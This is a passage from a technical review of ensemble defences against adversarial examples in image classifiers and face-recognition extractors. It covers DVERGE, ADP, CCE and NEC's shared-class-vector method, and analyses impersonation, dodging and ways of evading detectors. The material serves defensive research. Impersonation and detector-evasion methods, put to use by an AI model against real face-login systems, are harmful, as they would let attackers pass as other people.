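DVERGE clearly outperforms ADP and GAL and loses little accuracy on unaltered images. But it protects much less well against transferred attacks when the attacker copies the training method. A bank could keep secret which method it uses, but relying on that would be unwise if the method is published. Against white-box attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.03, only the adversarially trained ensembles retain substantial accuracy.

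Increasing the ensemble to eight members raised DVERGE's accuracy to 65.0% under the first transfer test and to 56.5% and 10.7% under the two white-box attacks. Yang and colleagues also checked whether their attacks had run for long enough by increasing the white-box attack from 50 to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points, so DVERGE does not have the problem that the first re-tests of ADP exposed. However, the check used more steps of the same attack, and ADP's last few points of accuracy disappeared only under a different kind of attack.

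Lower transfer between members did not always mean a more robust ensemble. In a five-member ensemble, a larger budget for the altered training images made most pairs of members less alike, but 79% of the adversarial examples made against the second member then fooled the fourth. The larger budget raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 57.2% to 66.5% but lowered accuracy under white-box attacks from 48.9% to 42.3%.

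### When each member falls to a direct attack

Bui and colleagues examined why low transfer is not enough. They compared adversarially trained two-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, including one that also used ADP and one trained with their own method, crossing collaborative ensemble (CCE). The attack used 20 steps and a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

| Share of images | ADP | CCE |
|---|---|---|
| First member right when attacked alone | 31.0% | 41.7% |
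| Second member right when attacked alone | 33.1% | 41.4% |
| Joint attack: both members right | 25.7% | 39.9% |
| Joint attack: exactly one member right | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| Joint attack: neither member right | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Joint attack: ensemble right | 42.9% | 45.5% |

To measure transfer, they took the attacks made against each member, calculated how much more accurate the other member was on them than the member attacked, and added the two differences. The total was 59.3 percentage points for the ADP ensemble and 33.7 for the CCE ensemble, so attacks transferred less between the ADP members. The ADP ensemble was still less robust, because each of its members was much easier to fool directly.

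Bui and colleagues conclude that an ensemble cannot be secure against white-box attacks unless its members withstand direct attacks, but their figures don't establish so strict a rule. The ADP ensemble was about 11 points more accurate than its average member, while the CCE ensemble gained only about 4 points over its average member. Diversity helped ADP, but not enough to make up for its members being weaker than CCE's. This fits the linear model, in which multiplying a small margin by a modest factor still gives a small margin.

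The table also shows that the comparison between the two ensembles depends on the combining rule. The joint attack fooled both members on 49.5% of images in each ensemble, so the two would be equally robust if an attacker had to fool both, as an impersonator does when all members must accept. Under the same rule, an attacker trying to dodge recognition needs to fool only one member, and the attack fooled at least one on 74% of images against ADP and 60% against CCE. These comparisons are rough, because an attacker would optimise for the rule in use and not for the average.

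A side experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the idea that the robustness of individual members matters. They trained DVERGE ensembles using one fixed layer instead of random ones. Attacks transferred less between members when the fixed layer was the output layer than when it was an early layer, but the members were also easier to attack directly. White-box accuracy with a perturbation budget of 0.01 was 33.5% with the output layer and 39.3% with the early one.

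### Combining diversity with adversarial training

The natural reply is to make the members robust first and diverse second. In CCE, each member trains on ordinary images, on attacks against itself and on attacks against the other members. What it learns from an attack on another member depends on whether that attack also fools it. For the first of two members, the loss is

$$C(f_1(x))+C(f_1(x_1'))+\lambda_{p}\,p\,C(f_1(x_2'))-\lambda_{d}\,(1-p)\,\mathcal H(f_1(x_2')),$$

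where $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ are adversarial examples made against the first and second member, $C$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\mathcal H$ is the entropy, and $p$ is the probability that the first member gives to the correct class of $x_2'$. If $p$ is high, the third term teaches the member to stay right. If $p$ is low, the last term teaches it to be undecided. An undecided member has little influence on the average, so the second member, which trains on $x_2'$ directly, can determine the answer.

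Bui and colleagues compared CCE with adversarially trained alternatives, using ResNet networks and a budget of 8/255:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | One network | Three networks, trained jointly | Three with ADP | Three with CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 86.1% | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| Iterated, 250 steps | 41.4% | 43.8% | 45.1% | 48.6% |
| Auto-Attack | 16.1% | 18.4% | 17.6% | 20.8% |

CCE came first under both attacks, but the choice of attack affected the results far more than the choice of defence. Auto-Attack, a standard combination of four attacks, lowered every result by at least 25 points, while the best and worst defences were never more than about 7 points apart. Under Auto-Attack, ADP also fell behind the ensemble with no diversity term. Bui and colleagues used 1,000 images for Auto-Attack, so CCE's lead of 2.4 points over that ensemble could be partly chance.

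Their other experiments are more favourable to diversity. With plainer convolutional networks, accuracy under Auto-Attack was 25.5% for the jointly trained ensemble, 28.1% for ADP and 31.9% for CCE. On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 0.01, the figures were 15.8%, 23.0% and 25.9%. Adding diversity training to adversarial training can evidently improve robustness, at least against these attacks, although the gain varies with the network and the dataset.

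As the earlier table shows, combining DVERGE with adversarial training improved accuracy over adversarial training alone on unaltered images, under transfer attacks and under the weaker white-box attack, but reduced it under the stronger one. The trade-off was sharper with eight members. The combination's accuracy was 85.0% on unaltered images, compared with 79.4% for adversarial training alone, but 40.8% under the white-box attack at 0.03, compared with 48.9%. Yang and colleagues explain that a network of a given size can learn only so much, so the fragile patterns that DVERGE preserves leave less room for robust ones. Adding members also gives the diversity term more weight in the training loss, so a designer who does not correct for this could make the ensemble less robust to strong white-box attacks.

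### Detecting altered images

Some researchers use disagreement between members to detect attacks instead of trying to classify every altered image correctly. Pang and colleagues used ADP's determinant as a warning signal, assuming that an attack changes the pattern of the members' wrong answers. They tested it on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial images and reported that it was effective. The attacks fooled the ensemble nearly every time, but they were standard attacks that were not designed to keep the determinant normal.

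Bui and colleagues turned CCE into a detector by setting $\lambda_p$ to 0 and $\lambda_d$ to 5, which trains each member to make uncertain predictions on attacks against the others. The system then flags images with high-entropy predictions. Even with an attack budget of 1/255, a randomly chosen attacked image has higher entropy than a randomly chosen ordinary image 93.4% of the time. An ensemble of three ResNet networks trained this way also reached 91.6% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 86.1% for ordinary adversarial training of the ensemble. But the attacks were designed only to cause a wrong answer, whereas an attacker who knew about the detector would try to make every member give the same wrong answer with confidence.

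Tramèr and colleagues evaded a detector built on a single network by changing the goal of the attack. The detector flags images if the network's outputs change too much when the system adds random noise, and its developers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until the network's outputs matched those for an ordinary image of another class. The detector then caught at most 17% of the altered images, and none once the attack also allowed for the noise. Impersonation in face recognition already has this form, because the attacker tries to reproduce the embedding of a real photograph of the victim. If every ensemble member's embedding comes close to the victim's, the members agree, and a detector that relies on disagreement misses the attack.

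Requiring unanimity gave the largest gain among the nine defences that Mahmood and colleagues tested. In Buffer Zones, which Mahmood and van Dijk had helped to develop, each classifier applies its own fixed, secret transformation to the image. The system rejects the image unless all the classifiers agree, so an attack succeeds only if they agree on a wrong label. With eight classifiers on CIFAR-10, accuracy under one of the strongest black-box attacks was 66.7 points higher than for an undefended network, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 17 points. A login system that rejected that many more genuine users would greatly exceed NIST's recommended limit of 5% for false rejections. Buffer Zones would also do nothing against dodging, like any rule that requires all members to accept.

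## Experiments with ensembles of face feature extractors

The experiments in the previous section all used closed-set networks. The most direct evidence on face extractors comes from one project at the Japanese company NEC and Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Amada and colleagues published the full account in Japanese in October 2020. Four months later, *Adversarial Robustness for Face Recognition* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2021) added a comparison with adversarial training and a test with transferred attacks. The researchers found that diversity training designed for classifiers did not help extractors, and proposed a version that did.

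### Three small extractors under a joint attack

The ensemble consists of three MobileFaceNets, which are small networks designed for phones. Each outputs an embedding of 512 numbers. The networks trained on the 5.8 million images of 85,000 people that Deng and colleagues used, with the angular-margin loss and the same settings ($s=64$, $m=0.5$). The system compares the averages of the three embeddings.

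The attacker knows the architecture, parameters and settings of all three ensemble members, but not the training images. They attack the members jointly by altering their own photograph until its averaged embedding is close enough to the victim's to pass the threshold.

Amada and colleagues used three versions of the attack. The first, an iterated attack, adds steps of size 0.001 until it succeeds, with no limit on the total change. The second, also iterated, starts from a random point near the photograph and may change each pixel by at most 10%. The third, the Carlini-Wagner attack, takes up to 1,000 steps per attempt and searches for the smallest change that works. They ran all three on 500 pairs of photographs of different people, from a dataset the extractors had not trained on.

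An attacker with full knowledge of the system and no limit on the change to the image can nearly always succeed, so the researchers measured how large the change had to be. For each system, they plotted the share of successful attacks whose change had a Euclidean size below a given value. A lower curve means a more robust system. They published only these curves and a verbal description, so the study ranks the systems but gives no factor by which one is more robust than another.

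### Two kinds of diversity that did not help

The plain ensemble, three extractors trained without a diversity term, was about as robust as a single extractor but needed three times the computation at every login.

Amada and colleagues then added ADP, which trains ensemble members to spread the probability not given to the correct class over different wrong classes. They applied it to the identity probabilities that the final layer outputs during training, but it did not clearly improve robustness. They point out that the attacker works with embeddings, whereas ADP diversifies probabilities that a deployed system no longer computes.

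ADP also reduced accuracy. On CFP-FP, a test set that pairs frontal photographs with profiles, accuracy was 86.20%, compared with 89.60% for the single extractor. On AgeDB-30, where the two photographs were taken many years apart, it was 90.52%, compared with 94.22%. (When presenting the workshop paper, Amada and colleagues said that ADP had not sacrificed accuracy, but their table contradicts this.) The entropy term is a likely cause, because it rewards members for spreading probability across 85,000 identities, while the margin in the loss pushes them toward more confident predictions.

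Their next attempt, feature diversity promotion, applies the determinant to the embeddings themselves. For a training image $x$, let the columns of $\tilde F(x)$ be the three members' embeddings, scaled to length one. Training then rewards

$$\gamma\log\det\bigl(\tilde F(x)^{\top}\tilde F(x)\bigr),$$

which is highest when the three embeddings are perpendicular. There is no entropy term. The researchers tried weights $\gamma$ of 1, 10 and 50. Accuracy stayed close to that of the single extractor, but robustness again showed no clear improvement. In two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, feature diversity promotion spread the members further apart than ADP did, but not much further than they already were in the plain ensemble.

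Amada and colleagues attribute the failure to "a lack of true diversity among the feature extractors". Each member had learned its own class vectors, so the direction of an embedding means something different in each member. Suppose member 1 places Anna to the north and Ben to the east, while member 2 places Anna to the west and Ben to the north. An altered photograph of Anna moves member 1's embedding from north to east and member 2's from west to north. The two embeddings are perpendicular both before and after the attack, so the determinant stays at 1 even though both members now identify Anna as Ben. An attacker can therefore exploit the rotated-copy problem described earlier.

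If the ensemble members start from independent random weights, their embeddings of the same photograph should point in more or less unrelated directions. In 512 dimensions, unrelated unit vectors have cosines of about 0.04 in magnitude, and the determinant for three of them averages 0.994. The plain ensemble would then already score close to the maximum, so feature diversity promotion could raise the score very little. The researchers do not report the determinants, but this would explain why their maps of the two ensembles looked so similar.

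*Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (Ke, 2025) gives a different reason for avoiding the determinant in models that output embeddings: a value of 1 is hard to reach when the output has many dimensions. The opposite seems true for members with separate class vectors, where 1 is so easy to reach that it carries no information.

### One set of class vectors for all members

To fix this, all three members share the same class vectors during training. Anna and Ben then have one vector each, and every member is trained to place its embeddings of Anna near Anna's vector. Sharing also reduces the number of final-layer weights across the three members from about 131 million in total to 43.5 million.

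With feature diversity promotion added, training minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3}\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\neq y}\exp\bigl(s\,[\cos\theta_{k,j}-\cos(\theta_{k,y}+m)]\bigr)\Bigr)-\gamma\log\det\bigl(\tilde F^{\top}\tilde F\bigr),$$

where $\theta_{k,j}$ is the angle between member $k$'s embedding and the shared class vector $j$, and $y$ is the person shown. The first part is the ordinary angular-margin loss, summed over the members.

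Sharing the class vectors gives the determinant term an effect, because the margin loss draws all three embeddings of a photograph towards one class vector while the determinant term pushes them apart. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, embeddings ended about 30 degrees from their class vector. If three members' embeddings are each 30 degrees away in unrelated directions, the cosine between any two is 0.75 and the determinant is 0.16. If they are evenly spaced around the class vector, like the legs of a tripod, the cosine is 0.625 and the determinant is 0.32. To be perpendicular to one another, the embeddings would have to move out to about 55 degrees, which the margin loss resists.

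Amada and colleagues tested each component separately. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly on three sets of unaltered photographs. It also gives the researchers' description of robustness under the unlimited iterated attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack. LFW is a standard set of press photographs.

| System | LFW | CFP-FP | AgeDB-30 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single extractor | 99.30 | 89.60 | 94.22 | reference |
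| Plain ensemble | 99.12 | 89.71 | 94.15 | about the same |
| ADP | 98.90 | 86.20 | 90.52 | no clear gain |
| Feature diversity promotion | 99.40 | 89.94 | 94.13 | no clear gain |
| Shared class vectors | 99.26 | 90.94 | 94.93 | higher |
| Shared class vectors and ADP | 99.38 | 86.62 | 93.98 | no gain over sharing alone |
| Shared class vectors and feature diversity promotion | 99.40 | 89.97 | 95.15 | highest |

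Sharing class vectors helps on its own. Adding ADP brings no further gain, but adding feature diversity promotion does. The full method also came first under the attack with the 10% limit. Feature diversity promotion failed with separate class vectors but works with shared ones, which is good evidence for the researchers' diagnosis. This comparison is also better controlled than one with a single extractor would be, because every ensemble in the table has the same number of members and the same architecture.

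The gain in accuracy is less certain. LFW contains 6,000 pairs, so the difference between 99.30% and 99.40% is six pairs. The improvement on AgeDB-30 is larger, at 0.93 points, but the table gives only one figure per method and doesn't show how much accuracy varies between training runs. The full method at least does not seem to reduce accuracy, unlike most of the diversity training in the previous section.

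### The comparison with adversarial training

For the workshop, Amada and colleagues compared their method with an extractor trained on adversarial examples using Zhong and Deng's 2019 method. They report that the ensemble was more robust, and that it was more accurate on LFW and AgeDB-30 but less accurate on CFP-FP. The adversarially trained extractor scored 99.21%, 90.80% and 94.38% on the three sets.

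This result is surprising because, among image classifiers, adversarial training held up far better against white-box attacks than any method that trained only for diversity. Adversarial training normally reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered faces, as it did in the RobFR benchmark, but this extractor was more accurate than the ordinary one on two of the three test sets. The training may therefore have been mild, in which case stronger adversarial training could reverse the ranking. The researchers caution that their evaluation is less versatile than others. They do not report results for an ensemble that combines both methods, although that combination worked best against transferred attacks in the DVERGE experiments.

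In the black-box test, the attacker crafted adversarial examples on the single extractor and submitted them to the other systems. The proposed ensemble was again the most robust, even though the surrogate has the same architecture as the ensemble's members, which ought to help the attacker. However, the researchers plotted success against the distance between embeddings rather than the size of the change to the image, so one cannot compare the result with transfer rates measured at a fixed budget. The attacker also did not try to imitate the defence. As with DVERGE, the protection might shrink if the attacker trained surrogates in the same way as the defence, in this case three extractors with shared class vectors.

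### Does the method separate the members' weaknesses?

Amada and colleagues argue that, when the members share class vectors, an attacker has to turn every member's embedding from one common direction to another, which is difficult if the members respond differently to the same change in the image. That they do respond differently is an assumption, because feature diversity promotion uses only unaltered training images. It separates the members' embeddings of the same photograph, but its formula doesn't account for how those embeddings move when someone alters the photograph.

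The two can come apart completely. Take any extractor $g$ whose embeddings leave two of the 512 dimensions unused, and build three members from it:

$$f_k(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac13}\;g(x)+\sqrt{\tfrac23}\;u_k ,$$

where $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are fixed arrows of length one in the two unused dimensions, 120 degrees apart. For every photograph, the three embeddings have length one and are perpendicular to one another, so the determinant is 1. All three members can share $g$'s class vectors, since the added arrows are perpendicular to those vectors and affect every member's angles equally. But the arrows sum to zero, so the averaged embedding is just $g(x)$ shortened by a constant factor. With the threshold rescaled to match, the ensemble makes the same decisions as $g$ alone, and every adversarial example against $g$ works against all three members.

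Sharing the class vectors rules out rotated copies but not copies with a constant offset. Training would probably not produce an offset this large, because it multiplies every cosine with a class vector by 0.58 and so raises the classification loss. But a smaller offset that multiplies them by 0.71 still gives a determinant of 0.84, and part of the diversity reward in training might come from such an offset. Measuring the gradient alignment between the members, or the transfer of attacks from each member to the others, with and without the diversity term could show whether this happened, but the study reports neither measurement.

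*Deep Metric Learning with BIER* (2018) trains an ensemble of embeddings with an auxiliary network that reconstructs one member's embedding from another's, and rewards the members when the reconstruction fails. A rotated copy or a copy with a constant offset is easy to reconstruct, so neither would count as diverse. The method is meant to improve accuracy, not robustness. It is also difficult to apply to faces, because if two extractors both recognise people well, much of each one's output should be predictable from the other's.

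The gain from sharing class vectors alone may have an ordinary explanation, since averaging embeddings removes noise only if each direction means the same thing for every member. Amada and colleagues suggest instead that shared class vectors make the members easier to tell apart. But the shared loss does not push the members apart, and three identical extractors would satisfy it as well as three different ones.

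A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose every embedding lies 30 degrees from its person's central direction, these deviations are unrelated between photographs and between ensemble members, and different people's central directions are perpendicular. The table gives the resulting squared distances, with the threshold set halfway between the distance for two photographs of the same person and the distance for photographs of two different people. The last column shows how much of the starting distance an impersonator has to remove.

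| System | Same person | Different people | Threshold | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single extractor | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 37.5% |
| Three members, separate class vectors | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 37.5% |
| Three members, shared class vectors | 0.17 | 1.67 | 0.92 | 45% |

Averaging shrinks both distances by the same factor when the class vectors are separate, so the impersonator's task stays the same. When the vectors are shared, the deviations partly cancel but the difference between the two people remains, so the impersonator has to remove a fifth more of the distance. The modest rise in accuracy from sharing (from 89.71% to 90.94% on CFP-FP, and from 94.15% to 94.93% on AgeDB-30) fits this account. Such a gain would be useful, but it would come from cleaner embeddings and would not require the members to have different weaknesses. The assumptions are crude, since a blurred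 or badly lit photograph probably misleads all three members in similar ways.

Amada and colleagues gave each system the threshold that worked best for it, so the systems may also have had different false match rates. A system with a stricter threshold would resist impersonation better even if its extractors were no better, but it would be more vulnerable to dodging, which the study did not test. Setting every system to the same false match rate and adding dodging attacks would show, with little extra work, whether the thresholds explain the results.

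The attacks target the averaged embedding directly, the ranking was much the same under all of them, and the Carlini-Wagner attack is considerably more thorough than the ten-step attack that had made ADP look more robust than it was. But none of them is tailored to this defence. The study records the smallest change that an attack finds, so if the attack misses a smaller one, the ensemble appears more robust than it is. An attacker who follows only the averaged embedding could get stuck at an image where the members' movements cancel out. An obvious alternative is to pull each member's embedding towards that same member's embedding of the victim, and to repeat the attempt from several starting points and with several photographs of the victim. Given how ADP fared under re-testing, the ranking should be considered provisional until somebody tries this.

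All three members also share an architecture and a training set. This keeps differences in either from confounding the results, but it leaves open whether varying them would have made the plain ensemble more robust without any special loss. Varying the architectures helped little with Kariyappa and Qureshi's image classifiers, but nobody has run that experiment with this method on faces.

### The plain ensemble against the linear prediction

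An attack on three averaged members with perpendicular gradients needs a change 1.73 times as large as an attack on one, under the linear model. The plain ensemble showed roughly no gain. If a gain of up to 10% could go unnoticed when comparing two curves, the cosine between the members' gradients is at least 0.74 under the same model.

Taken at face value, this would mean that three extractors differing only in their random starting weights have nearly the same weaknesses. The comparison is very rough, however, because the formula ignores curvature and differences in margin. It also assumes a Euclidean budget, whereas the iterated attacks move every pixel by the same amount in each step. But the Carlini-Wagner attack does minimise Euclidean size, and the plain ensemble did no better against it, so the choice of attack cannot be the whole explanation.

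In *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2020) derived the same formula as a lower bound on the change needed to mislead every member, and built a training method on it. Unlike feature diversity promotion, this method works on the members' responses to changes in the image. One term pushes the cosine between any two members' gradients towards $-1/(K-1)$, the value at which $K$ gradients of equal length cancel. Another makes the gradients equally long, so that an attacker cannot succeed by concentrating on the most sensitive member.

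The second term mattered a great deal. Without it, successful attacks on ensembles of two, three and four networks fooled on average 58%, 37% and 34% of the members, which is little more than one member in each case. The ensemble's average had followed whichever network was easiest to move. The NEC method scales each embedding to length one but does not equalise the members' sensitivity, so a face ensemble could have the same flaw.

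With both terms and four members, the smallest successful change was 2.4 to 2.75 times as large for the ensemble as for its most robust member alone, depending on the dataset. By the formula, gains of this size correspond to cosines between about −0.10 and −0.16. Dabouei and colleagues describe their measured cosines as close to the ideal, which is −0.33 for four members, but the formula predicts a much larger gain for such cosines. This ensemble also fell short of the linear prediction, though it gained far more than NEC's plain ensemble.

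Their accuracy figures under attack are harder to trust because they come from the same ten short attack steps as the original ADP evaluation, whose results did not hold under stronger attacks. With these steps, adding the two terms to adversarial training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32.1% to 57.7% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.02. The paper mentions biometric identification as a motive, but its experiments used handwritten digits and small colour photographs, not faces.

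Gradient dispersion would be straightforward to apply to face extractors by replacing the gradient of a class score with the gradient of the distance between two photographs' features. Rotating the features or shifting them by a constant does not affect this distance. In 2021, Huang, Ke and colleagues trained an ensemble of image classifiers for both diverse high-level features and dispersed gradients. No test of this combination on face extractors appears to have been published.

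### Replications and other defences for faces

There also appears to be no independent replication of the NEC study, and later work has largely overlooked it. Kilany and Mahfouz's 2026 survey of attacks on face verification lists common defences under adversarial training, image transformations, detection and purification (removing the perturbation from images identified as adversarial). It does not list ensembles of extractors. Ke names only two earlier defences for models that output embeddings, both based on adversarial training.

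Ke's own defence is the most similar to the NEC method. It splits the training images at random into $N$ parts and trains each member on a different selection of $N-1$ of them. With three parts, any two members share half of their training images. The members also train on adversarial examples, and a further mechanism gives each member information about the whole ensemble's robustness. Ke tested the method on photographs of birds, cars and clothes, in a setting where the system groups unlabelled images by their embeddings. This setting is harder to defend than a bank login, because the attacker can alter both of the images being compared, whereas the bank's enrolled photograph is fixed.

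Ke reports that the method is much more robust than several adapted classifier defences, with a negligible loss of accuracy. The method includes adversarial training, so this advantage may not come from diversity. Splitting the data is at least simple to try on faces, and it doesn't require interpreting the directions of an embedding. However, with $N$ parts, two members share $N-2$ of them, so the overlap in their training data grows quickly as one adds members.

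An ensemble defence does exist for a related problem, the detection of morphs. A morph is a photograph that blends two faces, which a criminal might submit with a passport application so that two people can travel on one document. In *Robust Ensemble Morph Detection with Domain Generalization*, Kashiani, Sami and colleagues (2022) combined two transformers with a convolutional network. These members are more varied than NEC's, and a small additional network learns how to weigh their scores. The researchers trained the ensemble on adversarial examples from about ten kinds of attack, crafted to fool several models at once. They report better robustness than earlier detectors. But morph detection has only two classes, morph and genuine, so the problem of separate class vectors does not arise, and the adversarial training makes it hard to tell what the variety of architectures contributed.

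Diversity among face extractors can also help hide faces from recognition. *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (2024) computes a faint overlay for a person's photographs by attacking two extractors together. It chooses the pair by ranking all 28 possible pairs in a pool by how rarely their members fail together. The top-ranked pair gave the strongest protection, over 20% stronger than a randomly chosen pair. An attacker could choose surrogates against a login system in the same way.

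An ensemble of extractors also does not change the earlier stages of the system, and all its members normally receive the same aligned crop from one face detector. Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, altered images to fool the detector and a feature extractor together, with success rates of up to 100% against both in a preliminary experiment on one system. In a dodging attack, an attacker who can stop the detector from finding the face does not need to fool any of the extractors.

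## Comparisons of independently trained face extractors

The plain ensemble in the NEC study was barely more robust than a single extractor, but its members shared an architecture, a training set and a loss. Combining extractors that differ in all three might provide diversity without extra work. Comparing the extractors' embeddings of the same photographs would partly test this without running any attacks.

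### Mapping one extractor's embeddings onto another's

In *Canonical Face Embeddings*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021) compared ten pretrained extractors that they had downloaded. The architectures have between 6 million and 44.5 million parameters. The training sets range from 0.5 million images of 10,500 people to 17 million images of 360,000 people, and the losses include ArcFace and three alternatives.

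For each pair of extractors, the researchers looked for a matrix $M$ that converts one extractor's embeddings into the other's:

$$f_B(x)\approx M f_A(x).$$

They fitted $M$ on 11,856 enrolment images from IJB-C, a test set of photographs and video frames of about 3,500 people. They ran both extractors on every image, then used least-squares regression to find the matrix that brought $Mf_A(x)$ closest to $f_B(x)$ on average. For 512-number embeddings, $M$ has 262,144 entries and the images give about 6 million equations, so a good fit is unlikely to be due to chance.

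They also fitted a stricter map, limited to rotations. To find it, they multiplied the two sets of embeddings into one matrix, used singular value decomposition to split that matrix into two rotations and a stretch, and dropped the stretch. Unlike a general linear map, which can enlarge some directions and shrink others, a rotation preserves the angle between any two embeddings. If a rotation maps one extractor's embeddings onto the other's, the two extractors agree on how similar any two faces are.

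The test was ordinary verification on 457,519 other images. Each comparison paired features from extractor B with features from extractor A that had been passed through $M$. The table gives average results at a false match rate of 1%.

| Embeddings compared | Genuine pairs accepted |
|---|---|
| Both from the same extractor | 96% |
| One converted by a linear map | 95% |
| One converted by a rotation | 91% |

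By this test, extractors with different architectures, training data and losses produce embeddings that are nearly rotations of one another. For many pairs, a rotation fitted on only 256 images worked almost as well. Since 256 embeddings span at most half of the 512 dimensions, the embeddings of ordinary faces seem to vary mostly within a much smaller subspace.

Two features of the test make the extractors look more alike than they might at a bank. The test used a false match rate of 1%, which is a hundred times NIST's limit, and some of the maps failed at stricter thresholds. The researchers also averaged the embeddings of all the images in each IJB-C template before comparing templates. Averaging cancels some of the errors that an extractor makes on single photographs, and two extractors would be most likely to differ in those errors.

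The exception among the ten extractors was trained on the largest dataset, with a loss that used a random 10% of the identities at a time. It was as accurate as a counterpart trained on all the identities, but its embeddings mapped poorly to those of three weaker extractors. McNeely-White and colleagues suggest that the sampling pushed it towards a different representation. If so, sampling could be an easy way to get diversity. However, the exception mapped well to its counterpart, which mapped well to the weaker extractors. Two linear maps applied in sequence form another linear map, so a good direct map ought to exist. The failure may come from the fitting rather than from what the extractor learned.

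### Why the test needs unfamiliar people

In an earlier paper, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, showed that such a comparison can be meaningless for classifiers with the same labels. Let $C_A$ and $C_B$ be the final layers of two classifiers, so that classifier A outputs $C_Af_A(x)$. If the rows of $C_B$ are linearly independent, one can choose $M=C_B^{+}C_A$, where $C_B^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $C_B$. Then

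$$C_B M f_A(x)=C_A f_A(x)$$

for every image. The hybrid of A's features and B's final layer is exactly as accurate as A, even if B's own features are random noise.

The researchers therefore fitted their maps without the final layers and added a network with random weights as a control. Mapping features between ten trained image classifiers lowered accuracy by a median of 1.9%. Features from the random network never gave more than 5.5% accuracy. Even so, training on the same labels pushes classifiers towards similar features. Face verification avoids this problem because it uses no final layer and tests the extractors on people who were not in their training data.

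The same paper compared four face extractors on LFW. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 99.47% for the source extractor alone to 98.48% after mapping. Without mapping, accuracy was close to random guessing. This near-random accuracy supports the earlier explanation of why feature diversity promotion failed with separate class vectors, because it shows that the embeddings of separately trained extractors point in unrelated directions.

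It also suggests checking the NEC results by rotating the plain ensemble members' embeddings into a common frame after training and then averaging them. If that made the ensemble as robust as sharing class vectors did, the gain from sharing would come from averaging comparable embeddings and not from separating the members' weaknesses.

### Transformers and general-purpose models

The ten extractors of 2021 were all convolutional networks, and the people in the fitting images probably also appeared in the test images. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, addressed both limitations by including KPRPE, a transformer-based face extractor, and by fitting each map on 70% of the people in a dataset and testing it on the other 30%. The table shows the share of genuine pairs accepted at a false match rate of 1% when the map was a rotation.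 Without a map, the share was about 1%.

| Source and target | CFP, frontal photographs | LFW | CASIA-WebFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace to AdaFace (both convolutional) | 68% | 97% | 89% |
| AdaFace to KPRPE | 69% | 97% | 89% |
| KPRPE to MagFace (convolutional) | 58% | 97% | 89% |

On two of the three datasets, the transformer, KPRPE, matches the convolutional extractors about as well as they match each other. The difference appears larger on CFP, where the rotation from ArcFace to AdaFace found the right person among all the test photographs 99% of the time, while the two rotations involving KPRPE did so 77% to 78% of the time.

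Rubab and colleagues compare these figures with results for unaligned embeddings, not with each extractor's own accuracy, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost in mapping. Rotations fitted on CFP accepted 87% to 89% of genuine pairs on LFW, so the low acceptance rates on CFP may be due more to the photographs than to the maps.

The study also covered ten general-purpose models not trained specifically to recognise faces, such as CLIP and the segmentation model SAM. Mapping between pairs of them gave an average acceptance rate of only 22% to 32%, depending on the dataset. These models differ more from one another, but that does not make them good ensemble members, because part of the mismatch arises from some of them separating people poorly.

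Similar geometry helps attackers even without adversarial examples. In a project for the US defence research agency DARPA, McNeely-White and colleagues received embeddings from two unknown extractors, fitted a map between them and linked faces they had never seen. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, used one linear map to move face embeddings into a general-purpose model's space, where an attacker can query them with text and turn them back into pictures with an image generator. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, rely on the same near-identical geometry to impersonate people to commercial services.

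### Why training may lead to a common geometry

Theory gives some reason to expect this agreement. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) considers models in which the probability of class $k$ is proportional to $\exp(w_k\cdot f(x))$, where $w_k$ is the class vector. A face extractor trained with a cosine loss and no margin has this form.

Suppose two such models, $f$ and $f'$, give the same probabilities for every image. The ratio between the probabilities of any two classes $a$ and $b$ is then also the same, and taking logarithms gives

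$$(w'_a-w'_b)\cdot f'(x)=(w_a-w_b)\cdot f(x).$$

Each pair of classes gives one such equation. With 512-dimensional embeddings, 512 independent equations determine $f'(x)$ completely, and the solution is $f'(x)=Af(x)$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix that is the same for all images. Getting 512 independent equations requires at least 513 classes, and face training sets have thousands.

Both face extractors produce embeddings of length one, so $A$ must preserve the length of every embedding. If the embeddings point in enough different directions, $A$ must be a rotation or a reflection. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) similarly predicts that supervised models approximately agree up to a rigid transformation, which leaves all distances unchanged.

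The theorem assumes that two models give exactly the same probabilities, which would require unlimited data and perfect training. It also does not cover extractors trained on different people, because the extractors' final layers then have different classes. McNeely-White and colleagues measured agreement between such extractors that the theorem does not guarantee, and they attribute it to the common task. Rubab and colleagues add that ordinary faces vary in relatively few ways, such as pose, expression and lighting, so a linear map can describe the relation between two extractors well for real photographs.

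### From ordinary faces to altered ones

The comparisons show that the extractors nearly agree, up to a rotation, on ordinary photographs. They don't show agreement on the adversarial images that attackers submit, so the extractors may still have different weaknesses. If two extractors agreed up to a rotation on every possible image, every adversarial example would transfer between them, as with the rotated copy discussed earlier.

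Two ideal extractors can agree perfectly on ordinary photographs even if one relies on the eyes and the other on the jaw. An attacker who altered only the eyes could then mislead the first but not the second.

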